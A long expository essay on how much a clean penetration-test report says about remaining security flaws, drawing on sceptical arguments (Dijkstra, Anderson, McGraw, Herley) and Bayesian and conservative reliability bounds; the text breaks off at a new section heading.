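# Variation between penetration testers and what a clean red-team report shows

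## Penetration tests and what a clean report says

In a penetration test, specialists attack a computer system on its owner's orders. They spend a fixed time, often a week or two, trying to break in, and then give the owner a report on the security flaws they found. Companies and public bodies order these tests to find flaws before criminals do, and also use the reports to show that they have been diligent. US federal agencies must test their security at least once a year and can use the results to meet legal reporting duties, as Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) explain in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

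Two competent testers can find different flaws in the same system. Suppose a hospital orders two separate tests of its appointments website. Both testers report that the server lacks an important security update. The first also reports that a patient who changes a number in the web address can read another patient's letters. The second misses that problem but finds that the search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so a stranger can copy the whole patient list. Both reports are correct but incomplete, and the hospital knows they are incomplete only because it has both. Researchers can measure how much such reports differ by having several people test the same target. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, for example, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals test a live university network of about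 8,000 machines.

Suppose a third tester attacks the same website and submits a clean report, meaning one that lists no serious flaws. If the hospital had ordered only this test, it would have a clean report for a website with at least three holes. What could it reasonably have concluded from the report?

### The kinds of security test

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent. It may be in the program code or in a setting, such as a factory password that nobody changed. Scarfone and colleagues define penetration testing as testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also has testers work like adversaries. But *CHECK penetration testing*, the NCSC's page on its scheme for approved testing companies, describes the test as a method for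 "gaining assurance" in a system's security.

A clean report is useful to a client who wanted assurance, but gives nothing to one who wanted flaws to fix. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* puts more emphasis on assurance. It likens the test to a financial audit, with outsiders checking that the organisation's own routine for finding and fixing flaws is good enough. On that reading, a clean report is mainly evidence about the routine, and an organisation without such a routine gets little from the report.

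Other kinds of test surround the penetration test:

- A vulnerability scanner is a program that probes machines and compares their responses with a database of known flaws.
- In a code audit, a specialist reads the program's source code instead of attacking the running system.
- A red team is a group that pursues a concrete mission, such as reaching one particular server, usually in secret and against defenders who are trying to stop it. AI developers use the same term for people who try to make a model misbehave.
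- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report.

The industry does not keep these labels distinct. Knowles, Baron and McGarr, in *Penetration testing market survey*, found that "penetration testing" in practice also covers vulnerability assessments, IT Health Checks and red team exercises. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve security professionals, most of them from around Central Europe, who differed on what separates a vulnerability assessment (a broad, largely automated sweep for known flaws) from a penetration test. The interviewees said that a vulnerability assessment takes one person two to four days, a penetration test takes one or two people five to ten days, and a red-team operation takes three or four people thirty days or more.

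More effort also does not mean wider coverage. A red team needs only one way in, so it has no reason to list the others. Scarfone and colleagues note that covert tests normally exploit the most basic flaws and do not aim to identify every flaw. If a red team fails, the owner learns that a skilled group did not reach one goal by the routes it tried. That may be very useful to know, but it is not the same as searching the whole system broadly and finding nothing.

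### Where an engagement loses flaws

Before an ordinary penetration test, the client and tester agree in writing which machines the tester may attack, by which methods and at what hours. This agreement already rules out finding some flaws. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that its owner considers too important to risk in a test. The database is excluded, so the report omits any flaws it has. The client may also forbid techniques that could crash a server, though an attacker won't follow that rule. Testers often work on a copy of the system so that accidents do no harm, and Happe and Cito found that clients commonly provide one for penetration tests. The copy seldom matches the original exactly, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that testers miss flaws as a result.

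Whether a test finds a flaw can also depend on who does the testing. NCSC vets the companies in its CHECK scheme for technical competence, but its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) states that NCSC has not assessed any company's ability to research and analyse specialist technologies, such as the systems that control industrial plant. Turner's *NCSC Shares Advice on How to Really Challenge Pen Testers* reports the agency's warning that testers without experience of such plant could overlook flaws specific to it. An approved company can therefore give a clean report on a system that its tester did not understand very well.

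Testers also work to a time limit, while attackers, as Scarfone and colleagues observe, can take whatever time they need. A tester with ten eight-hour days on a network the size of the university's would have 36 seconds for each machine, so in practice testers rely on automated scans and choose where to look closely. Happe and Cito's interviewees said that they frequently had to abandon decoding an industrial system's private communication protocol because the agreed time ran out. NCSC tells customers to agree "a realistic amount of time" for a thorough test, but leaves open how long that is.

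Testers first find out which machines are running and which services they offer, then compare these with databases of known flaws and with their own knowledge. They miss any machine that is off that week, and a firewall between them and the target may hide a flaw by blocking some of their probes. A scanner detects only what its database describes, while a person can spot new or obscure flaws but works far more slowly. Experienced testers look where they have learned that flaws tend to be, and Happe and Cito point out that they may therefore keep finding flaws in those areas and never learn about the ones elsewhere.

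Scanners raise many false alarms, so when something looks wrong, the tester tries to exploit it. A successful attack proves that the flaw is real, but a failed one proves much less. Happe and Cito describe a common case in which the tester sends a malicious request and gets back an error, which may come from a flaw, a working filter, or an ordinary bug that can't be exploited. A tester with two days left will probably move to the next lead, as NIST also advises. That is sensible under a deadline, but an attacker with more time may return to the same error and find a way in.

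Each confirmed flaw then receives a severity rating. A clean report is one without *serious* flaws, so whether a report is clean depends on these ratings. Suppose one page of a website reveals staff user names and the login page allows unlimited password guesses. A tester could fairly rate each flaw as minor, but together they may let a patient intruder into a staff account. Scarfone and colleagues describe this problem with scanners, which can give low ratings to several flaws that are dangerous in combination and so leave the assessor "falsely confident". Penetration testers look for such combinations, which is one good reason to hire them. Rating scales also differ between scanners. One may use three levels and another five, so a report can be clean on one scale and not on the other.

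A penetration test report describes the system as it stood during the test. Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment a snapshot, and they note that administrators sometimes tighten the settings before the testers arrive and restore the old ones after they leave. In that case, the system can still have a flaw even if the tester missed nothing.

A typical penetration-test report describes the flaws found, rates them and recommends repairs. If the testers found no flaws, the report contains very little unless they add an account of what they attempted. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that assessors log each step, including the tool, target and command. For social engineering (tricking staff into giving away passwords, for example), they want the final report to include the tactics that failed. Including failed attempts matters most in a clean penetration-test report, because without them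 a reader cannot distinguish a system that withstood two weeks of competent attack from one that the tester hardly reached.

### Four statements in one empty list

People take a clean report to support at least four statements:

1. This tester found nothing serious.
2. A competent tester would find nothing serious.
3. An attacker would find nothing serious.
4. Nothing serious is there.

Only the first is an observation, and each of the others is an inference that needs support from outside the report. When a manager tells the board that the penetration test "came back clean", the manager is reporting what one tester found, but the board most likely hears a statement about attackers.

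Before generalizing from this tester to competent testers, we need to know how much testers resemble each other. The hospital's first two differed too much, since fixing only the flaws on either one's list would have left a way into patient records. Attackers differ from testers mainly in having more time and fewer rules, but testers have advantages too. Clients often give them user accounts and technical details, and Happe and Cito found that clients commonly switch off firewalls or request limits to speed up the work. A tester with that help can find flaws that an outsider might never reach. A competent tester may therefore find something where most attackers would fail, so the claim that attackers would find nothing is not always stronger than the claim that competent testers would find nothing.

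The last statement, that nothing serious is there, is by far the hardest to support. Turner reports NCSC's view that complex systems are rarely free of vulnerabilities. If that is right, the owner of a complex system should expect flaws even after a clean test. But NCSC's view covers flaws of every severity, so it does not establish whether a serious one remains.

The NCSC compares a penetration test to a visit to the doctor to check for problems such as high blood pressure. A medical test can miss an illness the patient has, which doctors call a false negative. In security testing, a false negative is a flaw that is present but that the tester does not report. Researchers can measure how often a medical test fails by studying it on patients whose condition they already know, but the owner of a computer system normally receives a clean report without such a figure.

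The *detection probability* is the chance that a given tester, with given tools and hours, finds a flaw that is present. It depends on the flaw as much as on the tester. A missing update on a machine that the scanner can reach is easy to find, while nearly every tester may miss a weakness that appears only when somebody combines three unusual requests. The *miss rate* is the share of the flaws present that a tester does not find. If the hospital's website has exactly three flaws, each of the first two testers missed one in three, and the third tester missed all of them. But nobody at the hospital knows how many flaws there are. If a fourth tester found two more, the miss rate of each of the first two would rise from one in three to three in five, even though their reports had not changed.

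This is why people who accept everything above can still disagree about what a clean report is worth. Some hold that an owner learns little from it about whether flaws remain, because a tester can easily miss flaws that are there. Others treat it as evidence whose weight one can calculate from an estimate of the chance that this tester would have found a serious flaw if there were one. Still others make no claim about whether flaws remain, and take the report to show that the system resisted a stated effort, meaning a certain number of days of work by people of a certain skill, using certain tools under certain rules.

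## The view that a clean report says little about remaining flaws

Sceptics about clean reports start from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 observation that software testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. A tester can run a program on only some of its possible inputs. A program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers accepts about 18 billion billion different pairs, and a computer would need 585 years to check them all at a billion pairs a second. Anyone who stops sooner has to assume that the program handles the untested pairs the way it handled the tested ones. That assumption is riskier in security than in arithmetic, because an attacker looks for the inputs that the program handles differently.

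Dijkstra's remark is about proof, though, and an owner may accept weaker evidence. Someone who has searched half the house for lost keys without finding them has some reason to think they are not in the house. Similarly, a search that finds no serious flaw can lower the probability that one exists. To show that a clean report is only weak evidence, sceptics have to show that it lowers this probability only slightly, either because the search was too short or because the testers looked in the wrong places.

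### A carefully built system with serious holes

Multics was an operating system that let many people share one computer, and its designers had made security a goal from the start. Two US Air Force officers analysed its weaknesses between March 1972 and June 1973 and reported serious ones in *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974). In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) judged that Multics had been more secure than other systems of its day and than those of 2002. If a system built with that much care had serious flaws, the owner of an ordinary system should expect some too, and should doubt the test if the report lists none.

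The case also counts against the sceptics, because Karger and Schell found the holes. If an equally skilled team had worked on Multics for over a year and found nothing, its owners would have had some reason for confidence.

Karger and Schell showed that an attacker could subvert Multics's protections with malicious software such as a trap door, hidden code that lets in anyone who supplies a secret input. They considered this result far more important than any single flaw. A tester who does not know the input sees a program that behaves normally, so more testing is a poor remedy. They concluded that Multics needed to be restructured around a "security kernel", a core that specialists could verify, before it could face professional attackers.

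### A million bugs and one attacker

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, whereas a defender has to find and fix all of them. Anderson (2001) illustrates this in *Why Information Security is Hard* by supposing that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker from the Irish Republican Army wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The army's defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs on staff and 10 million hours of testing a year.

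If bugs surface at random and at a constant rate, the chance that a tester finds a particular bug in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average time that the bug takes to surface. When *t* is much smaller than *T*, this is roughly *t*/*T*. The attacker therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any particular bug in a year, but there are a million of them, so he finds about one. The defender has a chance of about 1% on each bug and finds about 10,000. Anderson's published totals for the defender are ten times too high:

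| | Figure in Anderson | Figure from his assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs the attacker finds in a year | 1 | about 1 |
| Bugs the defender finds in a year | 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug after one year | 10% | about 1% |
| The same chance after ten years | certain | about 10% |

The slip flatters the defender, so correcting it strengthens the conclusion. After ten years the attacker has about ten bugs, and the defender has probably found only one of them. He would need 69 years for an even chance of finding any particular bug. (The published figures also disagree with each other, since a 10% chance each year adds up to about 65% over ten years, not certainty.)

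Anderson was writing about attack and defence, but on his assumptions a tester who spends 80 hours on this system finds 0.08 bugs on average, and so finds nothing about 92% of the time. The client would therefore get a clean report on a system with a million bugs almost as often as on a system with none. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, as Anderson allows, an 80-hour test would miss all of those more than 99.9% of the time.

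Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs are security-critical, the attacker needs 100 helpers to find one a year, but their 100,000 hours are still a hundredth of the defender's total. A new compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, might remove half of the critical bugs, and the attacker would then need twice as long. Or the makers could keep the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs, much as Karger and Schell wanted for Multics. Anderson thought this unlikely soon, because it would make applications harder to write, and companies that sell operating systems need to please application developers.

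This argument depends on the flaws being very numerous and individually very hard to find. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 flaws and that each takes a million hours to find. The attacker still finds about one in his first year, but the defender has a 99.995% chance of finding any given flaw in that year and most likely finds all 1,000.

Anderson also assumed that every bug is equally hard to find. If some are easier, an attacker with little time will mostly find those, and the defender will usually have found them first. If a flaw takes 1,000 hours of testing to find on average, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding it in a year, while the defender completes 1,000 hours of testing in less than one hour of real time.

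Under Anderson's assumption of a million bugs, a long clean test is informative. A tester who spent 10,000 hours on his system would expect to find ten bugs, and would find none in only about one of every 22,000 such tests. A clean report would therefore be strong evidence that the system does not have a million such bugs. It would be almost no evidence against ten such bugs, because the tester would have only a one-in-10,000 chance of finding any of them. The sceptics are therefore right about short tests, and about long tests when the few remaining flaws are very hard to find, although a part-time attacker would probably not find those flaws either. Anderson assumed the figure of a million, but the number of flaws in real systems has to be measured.

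### A meter with no reading for "secure"

Anderson's testers lack only time, but Gary McGraw, then chief technology officer of the software-security firm Cigital, worried that tests target the wrong places. His *Beyond the Badness-ometer* (2006) compares penetration testing of software to a meter whose scale runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". Software that fails the tests is in bad shape, but if it passes, the owner knows only that it passed those tests.

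McGraw mainly criticized automated tools that send prepared malicious inputs to a program from outside. *Software Security: The Badness-ometer*, an extract from his book posted on a Princeton University blog, points out that these tools test only what arrives through the ordinary web connection, while the program may also take input from outside libraries or other components. Real attackers take the software apart to learn how it works. If a flaw lies where the tool never looks, its detection probability is zero however long the tool runs. McGraw had a higher opinion of penetration tests on networks, where specialists know what the right settings are and a tester can check for them. A clean report on a firewall's settings can therefore mean more than a clean report on a company's own program.

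Skilled testers are not limited to a prepared list of inputs. In *ddj*, a post to the Secure Coding mailing list, Nash (2006) conceded that testers can never try every attack, but objected that good ones keep up with the latest methods and so cover the relevant attacks quite well. McGraw replied that he mostly agreed. He ranked penetration testing third among the practices in his book, though he thought it a bad way to start on software security. He also answered "Right on the money" when a reader of the blog extract suggested that thorough enough testing which finds no bugs may indicate that there are no major ones.

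So McGraw, who invented the badness-ometer, accepted that some clean results are informative. But the same reader had called thorough testing "a big if" in complex domains. SANS's *whats the point of application pen testing* quotes a passage on this difficulty from McGraw's book, where he asks how many tests a team should run before it gives up and decides the system is "secure enough". He gives no number there, and the canned tools he criticised cannot provide one.

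### Claims that no observation can refute

A tester who breaks in shows that the system is insecure, but proving it secure would require listing every possible flaw and ruling each one out. Geer and Harthorne (2002), in *Penetration Testing*, concluded that penetration testing can at most be a science of insecurity.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can show that a system is secure or refute the claim that it is insecure. Herley took security to mean that bad outcomes will never happen, and however long a system has run without a break-in, one may still come.

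The same problem affects any claim that a precaution is necessary. To refute the claim that a secure password must have more than six characters, someone would have to produce a secure password of six or fewer, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim, because a thief may still guess it.

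Even the weaker claim that a precaution *improves* security is hard to test by comparing outcomes. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes do not show that lifeboats are useless. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a precaution against it works.

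Herley presented irrefutability as a defect in a claim, though a sceptic may take all this as support. Someone who answers every clean report with "the flaw just hasn't turned up yet" can keep saying so after any number of clean reports, even about a flawless system. Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the claim would turn out wrong. A sceptic could replace "this website has a serious flaw", which no number of clean tests can refute, with "two competent testers with user accounts will find a serious flaw within ten days", which a clean report could refute.

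One successful attack refutes the claim that certain defences are *sufficient*, but Herley accepted that cases in which the defences hold corroborate it. A clean report is such a case if the test really challenged the defences. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly proposes that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. Under this approach, the owner states what the system is supposed to withstand, testers try to prove the owner wrong, and each flaw they find forces a correction.

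### Where the sceptics would spend the money

Penetration testing can still be worth the money. The hospital with the appointments website gained a great deal from the two tests that found holes. Schneier, in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, rejected both the view that such tests are essential and the view that they are useless, and McGraw hoped that everyone would buy a badness-ometer, because most would be shocked by the reading. The sceptics advise against paying for a clean report as reassurance. Thinkst's *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today* (2012), a critique from inside the trade, suggests asking whether the company would bet that nobody will hack its chief financial officer tomorrow. A company that would still refuse the bet just after receiving a clean report has gained little reassurance from it.

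The sceptics would also rather spend money on preventing flaws than on looking for them. In a magazine column on testing tools, McGraw told organisations that they would do better to spend the money on building better software. Irvine (2000), in *Security: Where Testing Fails*, held that developers must build systems to resist penetration. Anderson's example shows how large the difference could be. If 10,000 of the million bugs are security-critical, an extra 1,000 hours of testing finds on average a hundredth of one, while the new compiler removes 5,000. The defender would need 69 years of testing to find as many. Anderson assumes, however, that every bug is extremely hard to find. If a few easy flaws make up most of the danger, a week of testing may be a better use of the money.

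Herley's argument makes the advice harder to follow than it sounds. If no observation can show that a precaution is unnecessary, organisations keep adding precautions and never drop any. Herley's example is the rule that every account needs its own password. A person with 100 accounts and strong random passwords would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi. Organisations can't easily rank precautions either. In a survey Herley cited, 231 security experts differed greatly on which advice to users mattered most. "Build better software" is itself a recommended precaution, so it also needs evidence that it works. The obvious evidence would be fewer break-ins, or fewer flaws found when equally capable testers spend equal time on the old software and the new. But a sceptic who accepts a drop in flaws found as evidence has agreed that finding fewer flaws in a test can mean that fewer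 exist.

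## The view that a clean report is evidence that can be measured

McGraw and Herley both allowed that some clean results are informative. If so, it should be possible to calculate how informative they are. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have an appointments website, and 600 of these sites have a serious flaw. A tester has an even chance of finding a serious flaw on a flawed site, so testing finds flaws on 300 of the 600 and misses them on 300. The other 400 sites also get clean reports, because they have no serious flaw to confirm. Of the 700 hospitals with clean reports, 300 have a seriously flawed site. A hospital that knows only that its own report was clean should therefore lower its probability of a serious flaw from 60% to 43% (300 in 700).

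The same reasoning works for any figures. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the system has a serious flaw. Let *d* be the detection probability, which here means the chance that the tester finds at least one serious flaw if there are any. A system is flawed and gets a clean report with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and it is sound and gets a clean report with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that a serious flaw remains after a clean report is then

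*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. With *p* at 0.6, it gives:

| Detection probability *d* | Probability that a serious flaw remains |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 13% |

Three hospitals could receive the same clean report and justifiably draw very different conclusions from it. A hospital whose tester had a 20% chance of finding a flaw has learned almost nothing, while one whose tester had a 90% chance has good reason to feel safer.

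The probability of a flaw before testing matters as much as the tester. *Bayesian Statistics in Software Engineering* (2016) gives the example of a static analyser, a program that checks other programs for errors without running them. The analyser is right 99% of the time, both on programs with a certain kind of error and on programs without it, but only 1% of programs are free of the error. Out of 10,000 programs, it correctly passes 99 of the 100 that are free of the error and wrongly passes 99 of the 9,900 that have it. A program that passes is therefore as likely to have the error as not.

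An owner can get some idea of *p* from earlier tests on comparable systems. If testers find a serious flaw on 30% of hospital websites, at least 30% of the sites have one. But this rate gives only the product of *p* and *d*. If *d* is 0.5, *p* must be 0.6, and a clean report leaves a 43% chance of a flaw. If *d* is 0.9, *p* is one in three, and a clean report leaves about a 5% chance. So an owner who overestimates the testers will also underestimate how likely a flaw was before the test.

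### Counting clean trials

Sometimes *d* can be calculated from the number of trials. If each trial independently has a probability *q* of exposing the flaw, the chance that all *n* trials come out clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so *d* is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A flaw that shows up in one trial in 1,000 has a 37% chance of going undetected in 1,000 trials and a 5% chance in 3,000. This formula is the counterpart, for separate trials, of the one behind Anderson's example of the million bugs.

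Usually nobody knows *q*, but a clean run of *n* trials puts an upper bound on it. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which (1 − *q*)^*n* equals 0.05. When *n* is large, this is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.3%. If *q* were higher than that, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that *q* is below the bound also depends on what was known beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

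The calculation relies on a widely used model that, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes, assumes that *q* stays the same from trial to trial and that the trials are independent. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo explain that each kind of input should make up the same share of the tests as it will of the inputs in operation. If a tester makes 1,000 bookings on the hospital's website without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often bookings fail, but not on how often cancellations do. Because tests and operation often differ, Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how to adjust the bound when the mix of inputs changes.

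### Even odds of another clean run

Engineers who assess the software in aircraft and nuclear plants have studied clean runs for decades, because they often have little other evidence. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence someone could have in a program that had run for a period *t*₀ without failing.

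They assumed that failures arrive at random at an unknown constant rate. To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they gave every possible rate the same weight. A clean run makes high rates less credible, since a program that fails often would probably have failed by now. Averaging over the remaining credible rates, they found that a program that has run for a period *t*₀ without failing has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving a further period *t*. After 1,000 clean hours, it has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. To have even odds of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

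Littlewood and Strigini wrote about accidental failures, but their formula also applies to a search for flaws if the same assumptions hold. Suppose a tester searches the hospital's website for ten days and finds nothing. With no other information, there is a 50% chance that another ten days of the same kind of search would also find nothing, and a 9% chance that another 100 days would find nothing.

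They admitted that complete ignorance was a rather unrealistic starting point, so they also considered an observer who trusts the developers. After a clean test of only 1,000 hours, this observer wants even odds that the program will last a million hours. One set of prior beliefs that leads to this result already gives the program a 45.8% chance before the test, so the clean test adds only about four percentage points. Someone who ends up very confident after a short test must have been nearly as confident before it.

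### A bound from the number of faults

An estimate of how many faults a program contains can replace some of that prior confidence. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) showed that a program that starts with *N* faults has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(*et*) after a time *t* in use, where *e* is about 2.718. If a program starts with 100 faults and runs for 10,000 hours, and its developers fix each fault as it appears, the expected rate is at most one failure every 272 hours.

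A fault that causes failures at a rate λ is still undiscovered after time *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*), so on average it contributes λe^(−λ*t*) to the program's future failure rate. This contribution is small if λ is high, because the fault has almost certainly been discovered by then, or if λ is low, because the fault rarely causes failures. It is largest at λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(*et*), so *N* faults together contribute at most *N*/(*et*).

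Bishop and Bloomfield needed three conditions:

- Removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures.
- The mix of inputs stays the same over time.
- Whoever runs the program notices every failure and corrects the fault at once.

They argued that the bound can still be used when some of these conditions are not met. If each fault has to cause three failures before anyone diagnoses it, the bound is three times as high. A faulty repair has less effect over time. They checked the bound against an experiment with three programs that contained 31 distinct faults in total, and most of the observed times between failures were at least as long as the bound predicted.

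However, the bound can be very loose. In Anderson's example, the defender tests for 10 million hours in the first year, after which the bound would allow the attacker to find 37 bugs in his 1,000 hours, but he finds about one. The bound also requires an estimate of *N*, which could come, for instance, from the size of the program or from the pattern of flaws found so far, as with the Good-Turing estimates described later.

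*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extended the theory to the chance that a program will survive a further period, including the case where it probably has no defects. That case proved very important for later work.

### Worst cases from partial beliefs

Bayes' theorem needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for so many numbers. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 75% sure that the program fails less than once in 100,000 uses. The assessor then calculates the least favourable result that any set of starting probabilities consistent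 with these beliefs could give.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, applied the method to an assessor whose only belief is a probability that the program contains no faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain why this belief has such a strong effect. If the program is faulty with probability *p* and a faulty program fails with probability *q* each time it is used, the chance of surviving *n* uses is (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)^*n*. The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays constant because a program without faults never fails.

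The difference from Littlewood and Strigini's result is large. The last two rows of this table apply the worst-case method to a program that has already completed a long clean run:

| Belief before the clean run | Chance of surviving as long again | Chance of surviving ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge, all failure rates equally weighted | 50% | 9% |
| 40% sure that there are no faults | at least 77% | at least 50% |
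| 90% sure that there are no faults | at least 97% | at least 93% |

The 40% row matches the hospital in the first example, which had a 60% chance of a serious flaw. Even in the worst case, the hospital does much better than the observer who knows nothing. But these figures are only as reliable as the initial 40%, and NCSC's view that complex systems are rarely free of vulnerabilities suggests that many owners could not justify that starting figure.

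Rushby and colleagues hypothesized that this reasoning also explains how regulators can sensibly approve a new aircraft, and they suggested experiments to test the hypothesis. Flight tests provide only about 1,000 clean flights, while the aircraft of one type may make hundreds of millions over their lifetime. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in a small fleet for six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet. The approach would be less safe for a website. A larger fleet does not make the weather worse, but a site that holds more patients' records may attract more capable attackers.

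More cautious assumptions can greatly increase the number of clean tests an assessor needs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many clean tests are needed to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. An assessor who starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602. They then kept only how much probability that starting belief gives to each of three ranges, and assumed the worst case for the rest. The number rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the line between two of the ranges. So an assessor who needs only 4,602 tests is relying heavily on the exact shape of the starting belief, which may have no evidence behind it.

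### When more clean tests lower confidence

In all of these calculations, the trials are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) considered an assessor who suspects that one passed test makes the next more likely to pass, perhaps because all of the tests are too easy or because whoever judges the results does not recognise a failure. They found that with even a slight suspicion of this kind, the worst-case confidence first rises as clean tests accumulate and then falls.

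If a scanner runs 100,000 times against a website and never raises an alarm, the owner should start to wonder whether the scanner is working. A moderately reliable website would probably have failed at least once in that many runs. The remaining credible explanations are that the website is extremely reliable or that the scanner cannot detect its faults. In the worst case, the second explanation becomes more credible as clean runs accumulate.

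Confidence reaches a ceiling instead of collapsing in this way if the program may have no faults at all. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 70% sure that a nuclear plant's protection system is free of faults. If this assessor also sees a 10% chance that the tests tend to succeed or fail together, their formula puts the ceiling on worst-case confidence at 87.5%. More testing of the same kind can't raise it, because a system without faults and a test that can't detect them would produce the same record. To tell them apart, the assessor would need other evidence, such as a demonstration that the test detects faults when they are present.

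How detailed the record is also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. A log may record how many mistakes the software made, but not whether each mistake was braking for no reason or failing to brake in an emergency. They found that an assessor using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. Owners of security reports should probably be just as careful with a bare count of minor findings.

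### Attackers choose their inputs

Critics object that none of this mathematics fits security, because attackers do not behave like random inputs. Suppose the hospital's search box fails only when someone types a particular string of symbols, which an ordinary visitor does once in a billion searches. After 10 million clean searches by ordinary visitors, the rule of three correctly puts the failure rate below about three in 10 million. But an attacker who knows about this kind of flaw will type the string on the first attempt, so for that attacker *q* is close to one. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that testing a program in one environment could not predict its reliability in another. Bishop and Bloomfield found that their bound starts again from zero when inputs reach a part of the program that earlier inputs never reached, and attackers look for such parts.

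This is a good objection to treating each request as a trial. One reply is to treat a whole penetration test as a single trial, with *q* as the chance that a competent tester finds a serious flaw. The trials then resemble attacks more closely, but there are far fewer of them. After one clean test, the 95% upper bound on *q* is 95%, which is hardly a limit. (This comes from the full formula, because the shortcut 3/*n* does not work for such small numbers.) After ten clean tests the bound is 26%, and a hospital would need 59 clean tests to bring it below 5%. The testers would also have to be as varied as the attackers, since testers who share blind spots provide less evidence than the same number of independent testers. Counting clean reports is therefore not a practical way for most owners to gain confidence.

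The alternative is to go back to the first formula and find out more about *d*. Critics are right that an owner hardly ever knows it, but a rough range can be enough. If *p* is 0.6 and *d* is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.5, the chance of a remaining flaw is between 43% and 55%, and the hospital should not rely on the clean report. The hospital can also start from the result it wants. For the chance of a serious flaw to fall below 10%, the tester must have had at least a 93% chance of finding one. If nobody can make a case for a figure that high, the hospital knows before paying that this test cannot give it the confidence it wants.

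Researchers can also measure *d*, for example by planting known flaws in a system and counting how many the testers find. This answers much of the objection, because the testers choose their inputs just as attackers do, but the measurement applies only to flaws like the planted ones. A tester who finds nine out of ten planted database flaws may have no chance of finding a weakness in the hospital's encryption. For flaws the tester has no chance of finding, *d* is zero and the formula leaves *p* unchanged.

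## The view that a clean report shows resistance to a stated effort

An owner who cannot estimate how likely the testers were to find a flaw can still know what they did. If two experienced testers spend ten days each on the hospital's appointments website and find no way in, the site has withstood twenty days of expert work. On the third view, a clean report shows only this, which is often enough for a buyer. If the hospital mainly fears a thief who gives up after a weekend, it can accept flaws that the testers did not find in twenty days.

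Buyers of safes already think this way. Bellevue University points out that Underwriters Laboratory, a US testing company, bases its ratings partly on how long a safe must withstand a burglary attempt. Buyers understand that a burglar with enough time could open a safe with a thirty-minute rating, so a shop chooses one that will hold out longer than a burglar has before the guard comes round. Engineers can write requirements for computer systems in the same form. Sanders gives the example of a messaging system that had to keep all its critical functions running under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months of planning.

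### Hours of red-team work

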